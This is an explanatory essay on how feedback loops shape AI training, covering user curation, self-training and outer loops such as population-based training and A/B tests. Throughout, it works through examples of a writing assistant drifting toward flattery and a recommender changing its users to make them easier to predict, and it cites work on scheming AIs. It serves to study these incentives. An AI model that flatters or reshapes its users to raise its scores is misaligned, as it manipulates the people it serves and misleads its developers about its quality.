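Some training loops move steadily in one direction even though nobody has chosen among the outputs. One cause is how developers generate text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its likelier options. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. If the writing assistant sampled between its two kinds of reply at a temperature of 0.3, its share of flattery would fall from 10% to less than 0.1% in one round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that test error rose faster at 0.3 than at 1 when they replaced the data each round. The Wikipedia experiment used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so also favours common text. Its results therefore don't measure sampling error alone.

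In Wang and colleagues' news experiment, models trained on their own continuations shifted steadily. In one comparison using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share of right-leaning continuations began at 0.58. After three rounds, it was 0.71 if the prompts stayed the same and 0.74 if new prompts came from a user base that left-leaning users were gradually leaving. It also reached 0.75 with new prompts and no change in the user base, so the departures can't explain why the share rose more than it did with fixed prompts.

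Sampling error can't explain the rise either. With 5,000 examples per round, random variation would change a share near one half by only about 0.7 points each round, but the shares rose by 13 to 17 points in three rounds. The models must have been learning or reproducing their data in a biased way. The test may have exaggerated this bias, since it scored only one deterministic continuation of each article, and a small change in probabilities can change many such continuations at once.

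The size of the rise also depends on how developers retrain. The 8-billion-parameter model's share reached 0.71 when each round continued from the previous version, but only 0.65 when each round started again from the base model. Accumulating the data slowed the rise but did not reverse it. In a separate mathematics task, the gap between easy and hard problems shrank, mostly because the models got worse overall.

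No user reacted to any of these outputs, so a steady trend in a self-trained model isn't evidence that the model is being rewarded for its effects. Wang and colleagues also tried a version with a kind of feedback, in which a program scored the continuations for fluency and they trained the model on pairs of better and worse ones. The right-leaning share then fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61, while the prompts still came from a shrinking share of left-leaning users. This preliminary test suggests that even a filter that ignores politics can change the direction of a model's political drift.

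### Users choose and the next model imitates

Curation means keeping some of a model's outputs as training data and dropping others. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user can enlarge a favourite. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns to imitate only the Midjourney pictures that users liked.

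Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turn this into a mathematical model. A generator whose outputs follow the distribution p produces K of them, and a user picks one. Each output x has a reward r(x), which stands for how much users like it, and the user picks it with probability

exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))].

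So exp(r) acts as a weight: when two outputs are compared, one with twice the weight of the other is twice as likely to be picked. The next generator is trained by ordinary imitation on the picked outputs, and its training data includes neither the rewards nor the rejected outputs.

The distribution of the picks follows from a short calculation. The winning output can be in any of K positions, and each position holds x with probability p(x). The probability that the winner is x is therefore K·p(x), multiplied by the average chance that x beats K − 1 random rivals. When K is large, the sum in the denominator of that chance is close to K·Z, where Z is the average of exp(r) over everything the generator produces. The two Ks cancel, and the picks follow

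p(x)·exp(r(x)) / Z.

A model that imitates the picks perfectly has this distribution, and the next round multiplies it by exp(r(x)) again. After t rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(x)·exp(t·r(x)), where p₀ is its initial distribution.

Developers who train on human feedback usually arrive at a distribution of the same form by another route. They look for the model p that maximises

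(average reward under p) − β·KL(p, p₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from the starting model p₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The best p is proportional to p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β), which equals the result of t rounds of curation when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of imitating what users picked therefore have the same result as maximising their reward with β = 0.1. A developer who trains on rewards can choose β and keep it fixed, but in the curation loop the penalty weakens with every retraining without anyone choosing its strength.

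Suppose users give flattering replies twice the weight of plain ones. If the share of flattery is q, the next model's share is 2q/(1 + q). A share of 10% rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64% over four rounds. The ratio of flattering to plain replies doubles each round. After ten rounds, flattery makes up 99% of the output, even though every model has only imitated its training examples.

The first step is smaller when users have fewer replies to choose from. The share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 13% if users see two replies, and to 15% if they see four. But the same rise from 10% to 18% can occur when users see a single reply, if they keep flattering replies twice as often as plain ones and the developer trains on whatever they kept.

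For large K, the average weight increases each round by the variance of the weights divided by their average. At the start, the assistant's replies have an average weight of 1.1 and a variance of 0.09, so the average rises by about 0.08. The increase is greatest when the two kinds of reply are about equally common, and it stops when all replies have the same weight. Biologists use the same equation for natural selection, with the number of offspring in place of the weight exp(r). Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar lower bound on the increase for any K, and show that the model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs among those it could produce at the start.

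Preferences much weaker than two to one can still decide the outcome. With 100 picks a round and a weight of 1.01 for flattery, a user is almost indifferent, and the expected change in the first round is less than a tenth of a percentage point. That is too small to detect among random movements of three points. Yet by a standard approximation from population genetics, the chance that flattery eventually takes over rises from 10% to 21%. With 10,000 picks a round, takeover is practically certain. A larger dataset suppresses drift but leaves selection as strong as before, so slight preferences matter most in products with many users.

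This derivation assumes that the model copies its training data perfectly and can represent any distribution, that all users share one fixed reward, that only the outputs they pick enter the training data, and that there is a single model. Real developers also apply their own filters, which may remove what users liked. The derivation gives the direction in which curation pushes the model, but its estimate of the speed holds only under these unrealistic assumptions.

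Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. Each round, the generator made 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's estimated probability that a picture showed an airplane, the output had collapsed to airplanes after ten rounds. A second reward favoured pictures of any class that the classifier recognised with confidence. The classes' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. People who keep the clearest pictures or the best-written replies may likewise unintentionally change what a model depicts or argues.

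### Reference data as a brake

Reference data is training data that doesn't depend on the model's own deployment, such as an archive collected before the launch. If half of every round's examples come from such an archive, in which 10% of replies flatter, the writing assistant's share must satisfy

q = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2q/(1 + q).

The solution is q = 0.25. The share rises from 10% to 14%, 17% and 20%, then more slowly toward 25%. The archive prevents a takeover, but the users' influence still leaves the share above its initial 10%.

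| Share of reference data in each round | Flattering share where the assistant settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 11% |

In the Wikipedia experiment, where users did not select outputs, keeping a tenth of the original text prevented most of the damage. With the same share of original data, an assistant whose users prefer flattery two to one still flatters in 82% of its replies. Developers may therefore mix in enough real data to keep the text coherent but far too little to keep its tone from changing.

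Accumulation also protects less against curation than against drift. Suppose the makers keep every earlier example and add an equally large batch of picks each round. Flattery then reaches only 23% after four rounds, instead of 64%. But the original examples are a shrinking part of the total, and each new batch flatters more than the average of the old ones, so the share of flattery keeps rising, passing one half after 27 rounds and continuing towards 100%. It would level off if reference data were instead kept at a fixed proportion of the total.

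In the image experiment, Ferbach and colleagues mixed two parts of real pictures with one part of pictures curated using the reward for confident recognition. The ten classes stayed in roughly equal proportion, and the average reward rose before levelling off. When users pick from four options, the formal limit on how far the model can move from the reference data applies only if the picks make up less than a quarter of the training data, a smaller share than the third used in this experiment.

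Reference data can also limit these effects only if it comes from outside the feedback loop. If the archive is refreshed from the web each year, it can take in flattering model replies that users liked enough to post, and those replies have already been through the loop.

### When the choosers disagree or change

Users have different preferences, and some may not be genuine users. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. The real users' average reward continues to rise if the covariance between the two groups' preference weights is positive, meaning that outputs favoured by one group tend to be favoured by the other. This rise is no longer guaranteed if the covariance is negative.

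Wei and Zhang simulated users who preferred the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first, and then reversed the preference recorded for 20% of the pairs of images. Reversing pairs at random weakened the model's movement towards the preferred classes, and the results varied a lot between runs. When a simulated attacker used an algorithm to choose the pairs, the model eventually produced mainly the least-liked classes. Mixing in real images didn't restore the users' preferences, because it pulled the model towards the dataset's own mixture of classes. The attacker had a good estimate of users' tastes and knew how many of its reversals would succeed, advantages a real attacker might lack.

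Opposing preferences can also mix without an attack, when companies train on web pages that contain each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. Half of each generator's training data was real and half was curated synthetic pictures, some of them from the other generator. They then added 2,000 curated pictures to the warm generator's 8,000 examples. When up to 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, the extra curation made its pictures warmer. At a higher share, it made them less warm, because much of the added material reflected the other users' taste. The addition also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of curation.

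All of these studies hold people's tastes fixed, whereas *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models tastes that change. After each round, users' preferences shift part of the way towards the average of what the new model produces. With no reference data, the process can settle on any single kind of output, and users come to prefer it. A kind of output with a large enough early advantage takes over, even if users would have been just as happy with another.

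If the writing assistant's users adapt to the replies they see, the outcome depends on how fast they adapt. Suppose their taste can range from 1, where flattery has twice the weight of plain replies, to −1, where it has half the weight. It starts at 1 and moves towards the mix of replies they see in each round. If it moves a tenth of the way each round, flattery reaches 50% after four rounds, compared with 64% when taste is fixed, and eventually takes over. If it moves halfway, flattery peaks at about 20% and then dies out, because users see mostly plain replies early on and learn to like them before flattery becomes common. Neither outcome shows what people would have chosen without the assistant.

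Wei and colleagues also ran their process on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%, and when they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. But users began with the preference that eventually prevailed, and their tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. The runs therefore mostly show the effect of a fixed preference, and give little evidence that exposure to a model can create one.

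When reference data supplied 90% of each round's examples, the ten classes stayed close to equal whichever class users had preferred, so the starting point did not matter. The theorem guarantees a single outcome only under very cautious assumptions. At the strength of preference used in the experiment, it requires synthetic data to make up less than one part in ten billion of the examples, although the classes stayed close to equal with 10%.

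Developers could also choose reference data to protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep each of four classes at 8% or more of the output. A reference set weighted towards those classes achieved this while supplying only a third of the training data, whereas a set with equal numbers of every class failed even when it supplied half. The writing assistant's makers could similarly add examples of plain criticism instead of more examples of everything, provided they knew in advance that they would lose criticism.

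### Evidence outside the laboratory

For images, parts of the loop already exist. Ferbach and colleagues cite earlier work that found synthetic images in LAION-5B, a very large dataset collected from the web for training image models. A derived dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, contains synthetic images selected by a reward model trained on people's ratings. According to the documentation for those ratings, the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from rich Western countries. So a model that imitates such data learns to reproduce the preferences of a small group of raters, regardless of what its own users would prefer. Nobody has measured how much this has changed the output of any commercial image generator.

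Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% shows that the web holds plenty of AI-written text that could return to training data, but not whether the replies people post are representative of the ones they receive. To find out, researchers would need to compare a model's complete output, which only the company running it has, with the part that ends up on public pages. They would also need to know which pages survived the filtering before the next model's training. Without this information, they can't tell whether a model that flatters more than its predecessor learned to do so from curated text, from drift in a small fine-tuning set or from a deliberate change by its developer.

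*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the reinforced result, so that the range of ideas narrows and false beliefs can become fixed. The paper tests this in simulations and on logs of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In the logs, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or be used for different tasks. A loop through training data would take months, because people would have to absorb the model's ideas and publish them before the next training run could include them. A drop that begins with the release is more likely to come from the new model itself, or from how quickly people adapt to it.

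## How choosing between models can reward influence that training ignores

When users pick a model's outputs, they change what the next model copies. A company's choice of which model to release can also reward a model for changing its users, even if the training data stay the same. Krueger and colleagues built small experiments to show how this happens. An early version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a workshop in 2019.

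An outer loop is any process on top of ordinary training that chooses among models, checkpoints or hyperparameters based on their results. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. The shift is sometimes desirable, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the predicted crash. But it can also be something the developers didn't want, as when a news recommender becomes more accurate by making its users easier to predict.

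Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score, and absent otherwise. A present incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In ordinary machine learning, for example, an incentive to fit the test answers is always present because doing so would improve the model's test score, but developers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

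Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour it would encourage. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change its readers' views may still change them, for example by showing them a well-argued article. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's views fixed, because such a reward would treat changes of mind caused by good arguments as harm.

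A learner that ignores an incentive may be too small or have trained too briefly, so its behaviour alone doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training method reveals.

### A worse prediction now for an easier one later

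In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. If the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number one step earlier, the first number's variance is zero, which makes it perfectly predictable. Otherwise the first number's variance is σ².

The best prediction at any single step is zero for both numbers, with an expected total loss of 1 + σ². A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to its loss on that number but reduces its loss on the first by σ². If σ² is 1, its total loss is 1.25 instead of 2.

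Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, does not find this trick. It adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the numbers that just came up. For a prediction c of the second number, the expected loss is 1 + c², so gradient descent tends to move c towards 0. The slope of this loss does not include the prediction's effect on the next step. Learners trained by gradient descent alone passed this test and almost always passed the second test too.

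Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. DeepMind researchers had introduced this method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). It trains many learners side by side, and after every interval of T steps it does the following:

1. It scores each learner. In the unit tests, the score is the result on the last step of the interval.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
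3. It makes small random changes to the hyperparameters.

With large populations, the learners often failed the test by predicting more than 0.5 for the second number, even though the loss function and gradient updates had not changed. The outer loop copied learners with low losses on the final step, and learners tended to have low losses there if they had made the first number predictable one step earlier.

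The outer loop can't copy learners with predictions above 0.5 until some exist, but the noise in ordinary training is enough to produce them. If a learner moves its prediction a quarter of the way towards each new number, the prediction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.38 and is above 0.5 about 9% of the time. If the learner moves it only 1% of the way, the prediction is practically never that high. Selection can therefore also favour a high learning rate, which would be a poor choice if only accuracy at each step mattered.

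### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the round before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, to train myopic agents, meaning agents trained to count only the current round's reward. These agents should defect, so defecting counts as passing the test.

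Myopic agents without an outer loop learned to defect. Under population-based training, many cooperated, and this failure was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between outer-loop steps. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual agent that does well by cooperating, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

One explanation is that the outer loop optimizes reward over a longer horizon than the training inside it. To isolate the horizon's effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round, as expected if the longer horizon were responsible.

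But population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is that an agent's actions are correlated across rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is probably now receiving the reward for that. Selecting on the current round alone therefore still favours cooperators.

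In a small example from the paper, five agents all cooperate and earn 0, with no training except selection after each round. One of them switches to defection and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because its predecessor in that position had cooperated, but the original defector now earns −0.5. A round later both earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts copying cooperators over the defectors. By the sixth round all five cooperate again.

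Correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning, in the myopic form tested here, keeps an average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so most defections follow defections and most cooperation follows cooperation, which can make the two averages almost equal.

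In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, including those five, the agent failed to learn to defect in ten. All ten failures depended on an artificial start, in which the experimenters gave the agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its imaginary previous move to cooperation. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards therefore does not guarantee that it will behave as if it ignored them, though these runs give little evidence of how often such failures would occur in other settings.

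### The simulated news recommender

The third experiment resembles a product more closely, though its designers call it an extremely crude picture of reality. Ten types of user visit a site with ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network, trained by supervised learning to predict which article a visitor will choose. When it puts an article at the top of the page, visitors' interest in that type of article grows, and the more the article interests them, the more loyal they become.

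Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the user population. In half of the trials, an outer loop replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. These recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

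Users also changed without the outer loop, because every recommendation in the simulation influences them. To separate the outer loop's contribution from the effect of better predictions, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. They found that the recommenders under selection caused less change than the others below 60% accuracy but more above it, and concluded that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

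That reading is plausible but uncertain, since accuracy also rises when users become more alike. A high score is therefore partly a result of the shift, which makes it awkward to hold accuracy constant. In the simulation, the pattern also appeared only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The 60% figure is specific to this simulation and can't serve as a threshold for real recommenders.

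### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through copies of the environment. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. When a learner makes its copy easier, the next learner to use that copy benefits instead.

In the example with five agents, the defector now moves each round to a place that another agent has left. It keeps following cooperators and earning 0.5, while a cooperator who follows it earns −1 and is overwritten next. Defection spreads until all five defect, as intended. In the experiments, context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without an outer loop and removed every Q-learning failure. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated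 up to 20% of the time.

Swapping environments did not work for the news recommender. The method needs environments that stay interchangeable, and a system that changes its users makes them less so. The copies start with the same users but drift apart, so a network that has learned one audience is moved to another with different tastes. Swapping mostly made learning harder for the recommenders without an outer loop, and it had no clear effect on how much users changed under selection.

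### Outer loops in ordinary product development

Few companies run population-based training on live users, but many make choices with the same structure. An engineer may keep the checkpoint with the best live results, tune settings until a usage metric improves, or run an A/B test and release the winner. Bengio and colleagues treat choosing checkpoints by live results as a real danger even for a pure predictor. In their design, they allow checkpoints to be chosen only by measures computed from a fixed dataset, not by errors measured after deployment.

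*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes A/B tests as the standard way to evaluate changes on online platforms. Its example is a video site that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions: whether the user will finish the video and how long the user will stay. The company tries different weights on different users. A version with more weight on staying time shows more long videos, and the resulting data is used to train the prediction models that both versions share.

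Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this sharing in a recommender used by millions. The company had assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms, one of which promoted recent content more strongly. In countries without the stronger promotion, users engaged more with the promoted content if their country's viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that had it. The likely reason is that the shared system had learned from users in those countries. One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users.

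When two versions of a model share data, any benefit from one version making the data easier is split with the other, an effect similar to context swapping. Suppose a company uses the prisoner's dilemma rewards to compare a version that always cooperates with one that always defects, giving each to half of its users. If the benefit of past cooperation goes into a common pool, the cooperator averages −0.5 and the defector 0, so the company releases the defector. If each version keeps its own data, the cooperator averages 0 and the defector −0.5, so the company releases the cooperator.

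The second comparison correctly predicts which version would score better if everyone used it, which is what Brennan and colleagues want a test to measure. It also gives each version full credit for its influence on its own data, so the statistically better experiment can reveal an incentive that pooling partly hides. Pooling hides only the influence that passes through shared data. If a version changes its users' habits, those users usually stay in the same arm of the test, so their new habits count towards its score even when data is pooled.

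### How far the analogy holds

The unit tests failed most often with large populations, while a company may compare only two or three candidates. But selection weakens much more slowly than the number of candidates falls. Suppose the rate of flattery varies among candidates for the next version of the writing assistant, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and has a correlation of 0.5 with the live metric. If both follow bell curves, choosing the better of two candidates raises flattery by 0.6 points on average. Choosing the best of ten raises it by 1.5 points, and the best of a thousand by 3.2. With five releases a year, each starting from the last winner, choosing between two would add about three points a year. That is slow compared with curation, which raised the assistant's rate of flattery from 10% to 18% in one round.

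These gains add up only if later versions inherit them. Population-based training copies the winners' parameters, so whatever made them successful survives. A company that continues training from its last released model does something similar. If it trains each version from scratch on the same fixed data, flattery returns to 10%, unless the company has kept a setting that encourages it.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) makes this distinction precise with a mathematical model in which the chance of copying a network is proportional to exp(F), where F is the network's fitness, or score in the outer loop. Users' picks in the curation model follow the same form. When training is much faster than selection, a setting succeeds according to the average fitness of the networks it produces. Tuning would therefore increase flattery only if some setting, such as the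 share of friendly forum posts in the training mix, reliably produced more of it. But the paper's model treats fitness as a fixed function of a network and its settings, so it doesn't cover networks that change the conditions for their own success.

Real intervals between selections are also long. A company may choose between versions every few weeks, whereas models failed the unit tests most often when selection was frequent. Longer intervals mean fewer rounds of selection, but they also give slower effects time to influence which version is chosen. If the cooperating and defecting versions each start after a round of cooperation and keep their own users, the defector's total reward is 0.5 higher after one round, equal after two and 0.5 lower after three. Similarly, a two-week test cannot reward an effect on users that takes two months to appear, unless the effect is correlated with something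 visible in the first two weeks.

An outer loop does not always select for long-term benefits. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) found that a popular evolutionary method, which updates one model using a weighted average of many variants, failed to do so.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) accepts that outer loops can favour giving up reward now for more later. He imagines a developer who trains 1,000 agents over 100 games of StarCraft each, then keeps the one that does best in its last game. Any agent that could sacrifice earlier games to improve its last one would have an advantage. But he expects such loops often to be much weaker than gradient descent, and thinks that the loosest of them, such as researchers trying out methods and keeping what works, are weak enough to ignore when estimating whether AI systems will scheme for power. Ignoring them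 is reasonable for a complicated strategy that would need many small improvements in the same direction. But candidates already differ in tone, so a single choice between them can shift it.

The more serious objection is that the experimenters built in the incentive. In the unit tests, influence reduces immediate reward by a known amount and always increases reward one step later. Few products reward influence so predictably. The experiments show that an outer loop can change what a system learns while the loss stays the same, but they can't show that a particular chatbot or recommender would get better results by changing its users. The ChatGPT update that did well in A/B tests in April 2025 and turned out to be sycophantic is some evidence that live results can favour an undesirable effect. But users may simply have liked the flattery at once, which would explain the test results without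 any delayed change in the users.

*PopuLoRA* (2026) applies population methods to language models. Some models in the population set problems and others solve them, and the population did better on held-out benchmarks than a comparable system without a population. The training is a form of self-play, so it doesn't test whether selection would reward influence on users.

Little work directly follows up on the unit tests. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the original authors, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma to a language model but has no results. The game could be explained in a prompt, though the answer might depend heavily on the wording, or the model could be fine-tuned on the game with myopic rewards. The post would count continued cooperation after fine-tuning as fairly strong evidence that the system is dangerous. Even then,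 the model might cooperate because it is imitating people who plan ahead, or defect because it recognises the test from its training data. The original tests compare training methods that start from scratch, whereas a language model already has tendencies learned from its training text.

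## When a system trained by imitation comes under selection for its effects

Within a single year, a deployed assistant may learn from the web, from its users' clicks and from its maker's choice of which checkpoint to release. The loss function does not reveal whether any of this favours outputs for what they caused, since it can be the ordinary loss for imitation throughout. The answer depends on where the training examples and the release decisions came from. A behaviour is under selection for its effects when three things are true:

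1. The system's outputs vary, and the differences between them change something in the world.
2. That change alters what developers train on, reward or release.
3. The alteration makes the behaviour that caused it more common.

If the writing assistant only ever writes prose, selecting among its logged replies can't favour verse, even if users would love it. Even when outputs vary, a developer can select among them without selecting for their effects. For example, if a program discards ungrammatical replies before anyone reads them, the next model's grammar improves, but only because the program selected replies for their text.

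A company may also sell the assistant without collecting any data from its use. The next version, trained on the same fixed examples, would then be the same regardless of how flattery had affected users.

Retraining on the altered data may also favour a different behaviour from the one that altered them. When the lender forecast a default rate of 45%, its borrowers defaulted at a rate of 52.5%, and retraining raised the forecast to match. Feedback of this kind can change a model a lot, but it doesn't reinforce a forecast for the effects that forecast had.

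### Measuring selection with the Price equation

Biologists measure selection with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from little more than definitions. One group of things, the parents, contributes unequally to a second group, the offspring. Here the parents are the replies that the writing assistant produces in one round, and the offspring are the replies of its next version. Let z be 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for a plain one, so that the average z̄ is the share of flattery. Let w be a reply's retention, meaning the number of examples it contributes on average to the next version's training data, and let w̄ be the mean retention. The change in the share of flattery is

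Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

The first term, selection, is the covariance of w and z, which equals the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when flattering replies are retained more than plain ones. The second term, transmission, covers any difference Δz between a retained reply and what the next version learns from it. If the next version copies its data exactly, transmission is zero and selection accounts for the whole change.

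Suppose again that 10% of replies flatter, and that flattering replies have a retention of 2 and plain ones a retention of 1. Mean retention is 1.1 and the average of w times z is 0.2, so the covariance is 0.2 − 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing by 1.1 gives an increase of 0.082, so the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to about 18%, which matches the earlier calculation for curation.

Critics have compared the equation to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself but values it as a general definition of selection. To forecast with it, the developer must also know how users will react in the next round, and their reactions may change.

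Price also wrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is the extra retention that goes with flattery, here 1, and the variance of z is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. There is no selection if the variance is zero, as with the assistant that never writes verse, or if the slope is zero, as with a company that ignores its users' reactions.

Chance can also produce a covariance. If the developer keeps 100 replies at random and 13 of them flatter, flattering replies had higher retention in that round. Gardner avoids counting this as selection by defining retention as its expected value before the draw. Every reply then has the same retention, so selection is zero.

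A steady trend is also weak evidence of selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 20 generations of 1,000 singers, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs, and songs became simpler. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but tended to forget the surprising parts. In the third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot so much that songs still became simpler. The three trends look almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first version, was absent from the second and opposed simplicity in the third. The news-writing models that moved to the political right when trained on their own text changed through transmission, because nobody chose among their outputs.

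Even a real difference in expected retention may have nothing to do with a reply's effects. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that another factor can raise both a trait and its fitness. Suppose the assistant flatters 16% of beginners and 4% of experienced writers, with equal numbers of each. Suppose also that beginners are twice as likely to share their chats with the developer. Flattery then appears in 12% of the shared chats, compared with 10% of all chats, even though no reply influenced anyone's decision to share. A model that can tell the two groups apart will keep flattering each group at its old rate.

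The developer could rule this out by randomising which users receive flattering replies and checking whether flattery itself raises retention. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* cites work by Otsuka and Okasha that gives the Price equation this kind of causal reading.

One might object that a language model is not a population, since training adjusts a single set of parameters. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that the mathematics carries over. As a population of parameter settings narrows to a single one, the statistical slope between parameters and fitness becomes the ordinary slope of a performance function. The general update is

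Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where f is the push towards better performance, M rescales it, b includes effects such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. Gradient descent and natural selection are both special cases. In this broad sense plain imitation is selection too, because it favours parameters that fit the data. It becomes selection for effects only when the performance function, or the data behind it, depends on what the model's outputs caused.

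### No sharp beginning

It would be convenient to date the change from the day a developer switches from imitation to reinforcement learning, but the two methods overlap. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective of supervised fine-tuning as the sum over examples x of

μ(x)·R(x)·log π(x).

Here π is the model in training, μ is the distribution that the examples come from, and R is a reward, which can be 1 for examples the developer keeps and 0 for the rest. In the usual kind of fine-tuning, μ is fixed and does not depend on the model. But the model can also write the examples itself, with a filter to remove the bad ones. The objective stays the same, but μ then depends on what the model does.

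Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain that imitating filtered examples maximises a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises, the average reward. The bound follows from the fact that y ≥ 1 + ln y for any positive y. The average reward under π is the sum of μ(x)·R(x) multiplied by the ratio π(x)/μ(x). Applying the inequality to that ratio gives

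average reward ≥ Σ μ(x)·R(x)·[1 + ln π(x) − ln μ(x)].

Only ln π(x) changes during training, so improving the model's imitation of the kept examples also raises the guaranteed reward. The two sides have equal values and equal slopes when the new model is identical to the one that generated the examples, so the first small step of imitation is the same as a step of basic reinforcement learning.

Suppose users keep 80% of flattering replies and 40% of plain ones. If 10% of a model's replies are flattering, users keep 44% overall. A new model trained to imitate the kept replies flatters 18% of the time, and users keep 47% of its replies. Reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the original model would increase flattery until every reply flattered and users kept 80%. Imitation approaches the same result if the developer keeps training each new model on the replies users kept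 from the previous one.

The strength of selection depends on how much of the data passes through users and how strongly they prefer some replies over others. If kept replies make up a tenth of the next dataset and reference data the rest, the first-round rise in flattery shrinks from 8.2 percentage points to 0.8. If users are also only 10% more likely to keep flattering replies, the rise shrinks to 0.09 points. In Ferbach and colleagues' mathematical model, any share of curated data, however small, raises the average weight above that of the reference data.

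Reinforcement learning can also happen without selecting for effects in deployment. A developer might train a coding model to pass automatic tests before release and never update it afterwards. Its rewards would depend on what its code did in the test environment, and customers' experiences would not affect them.

### The behavioural selection model

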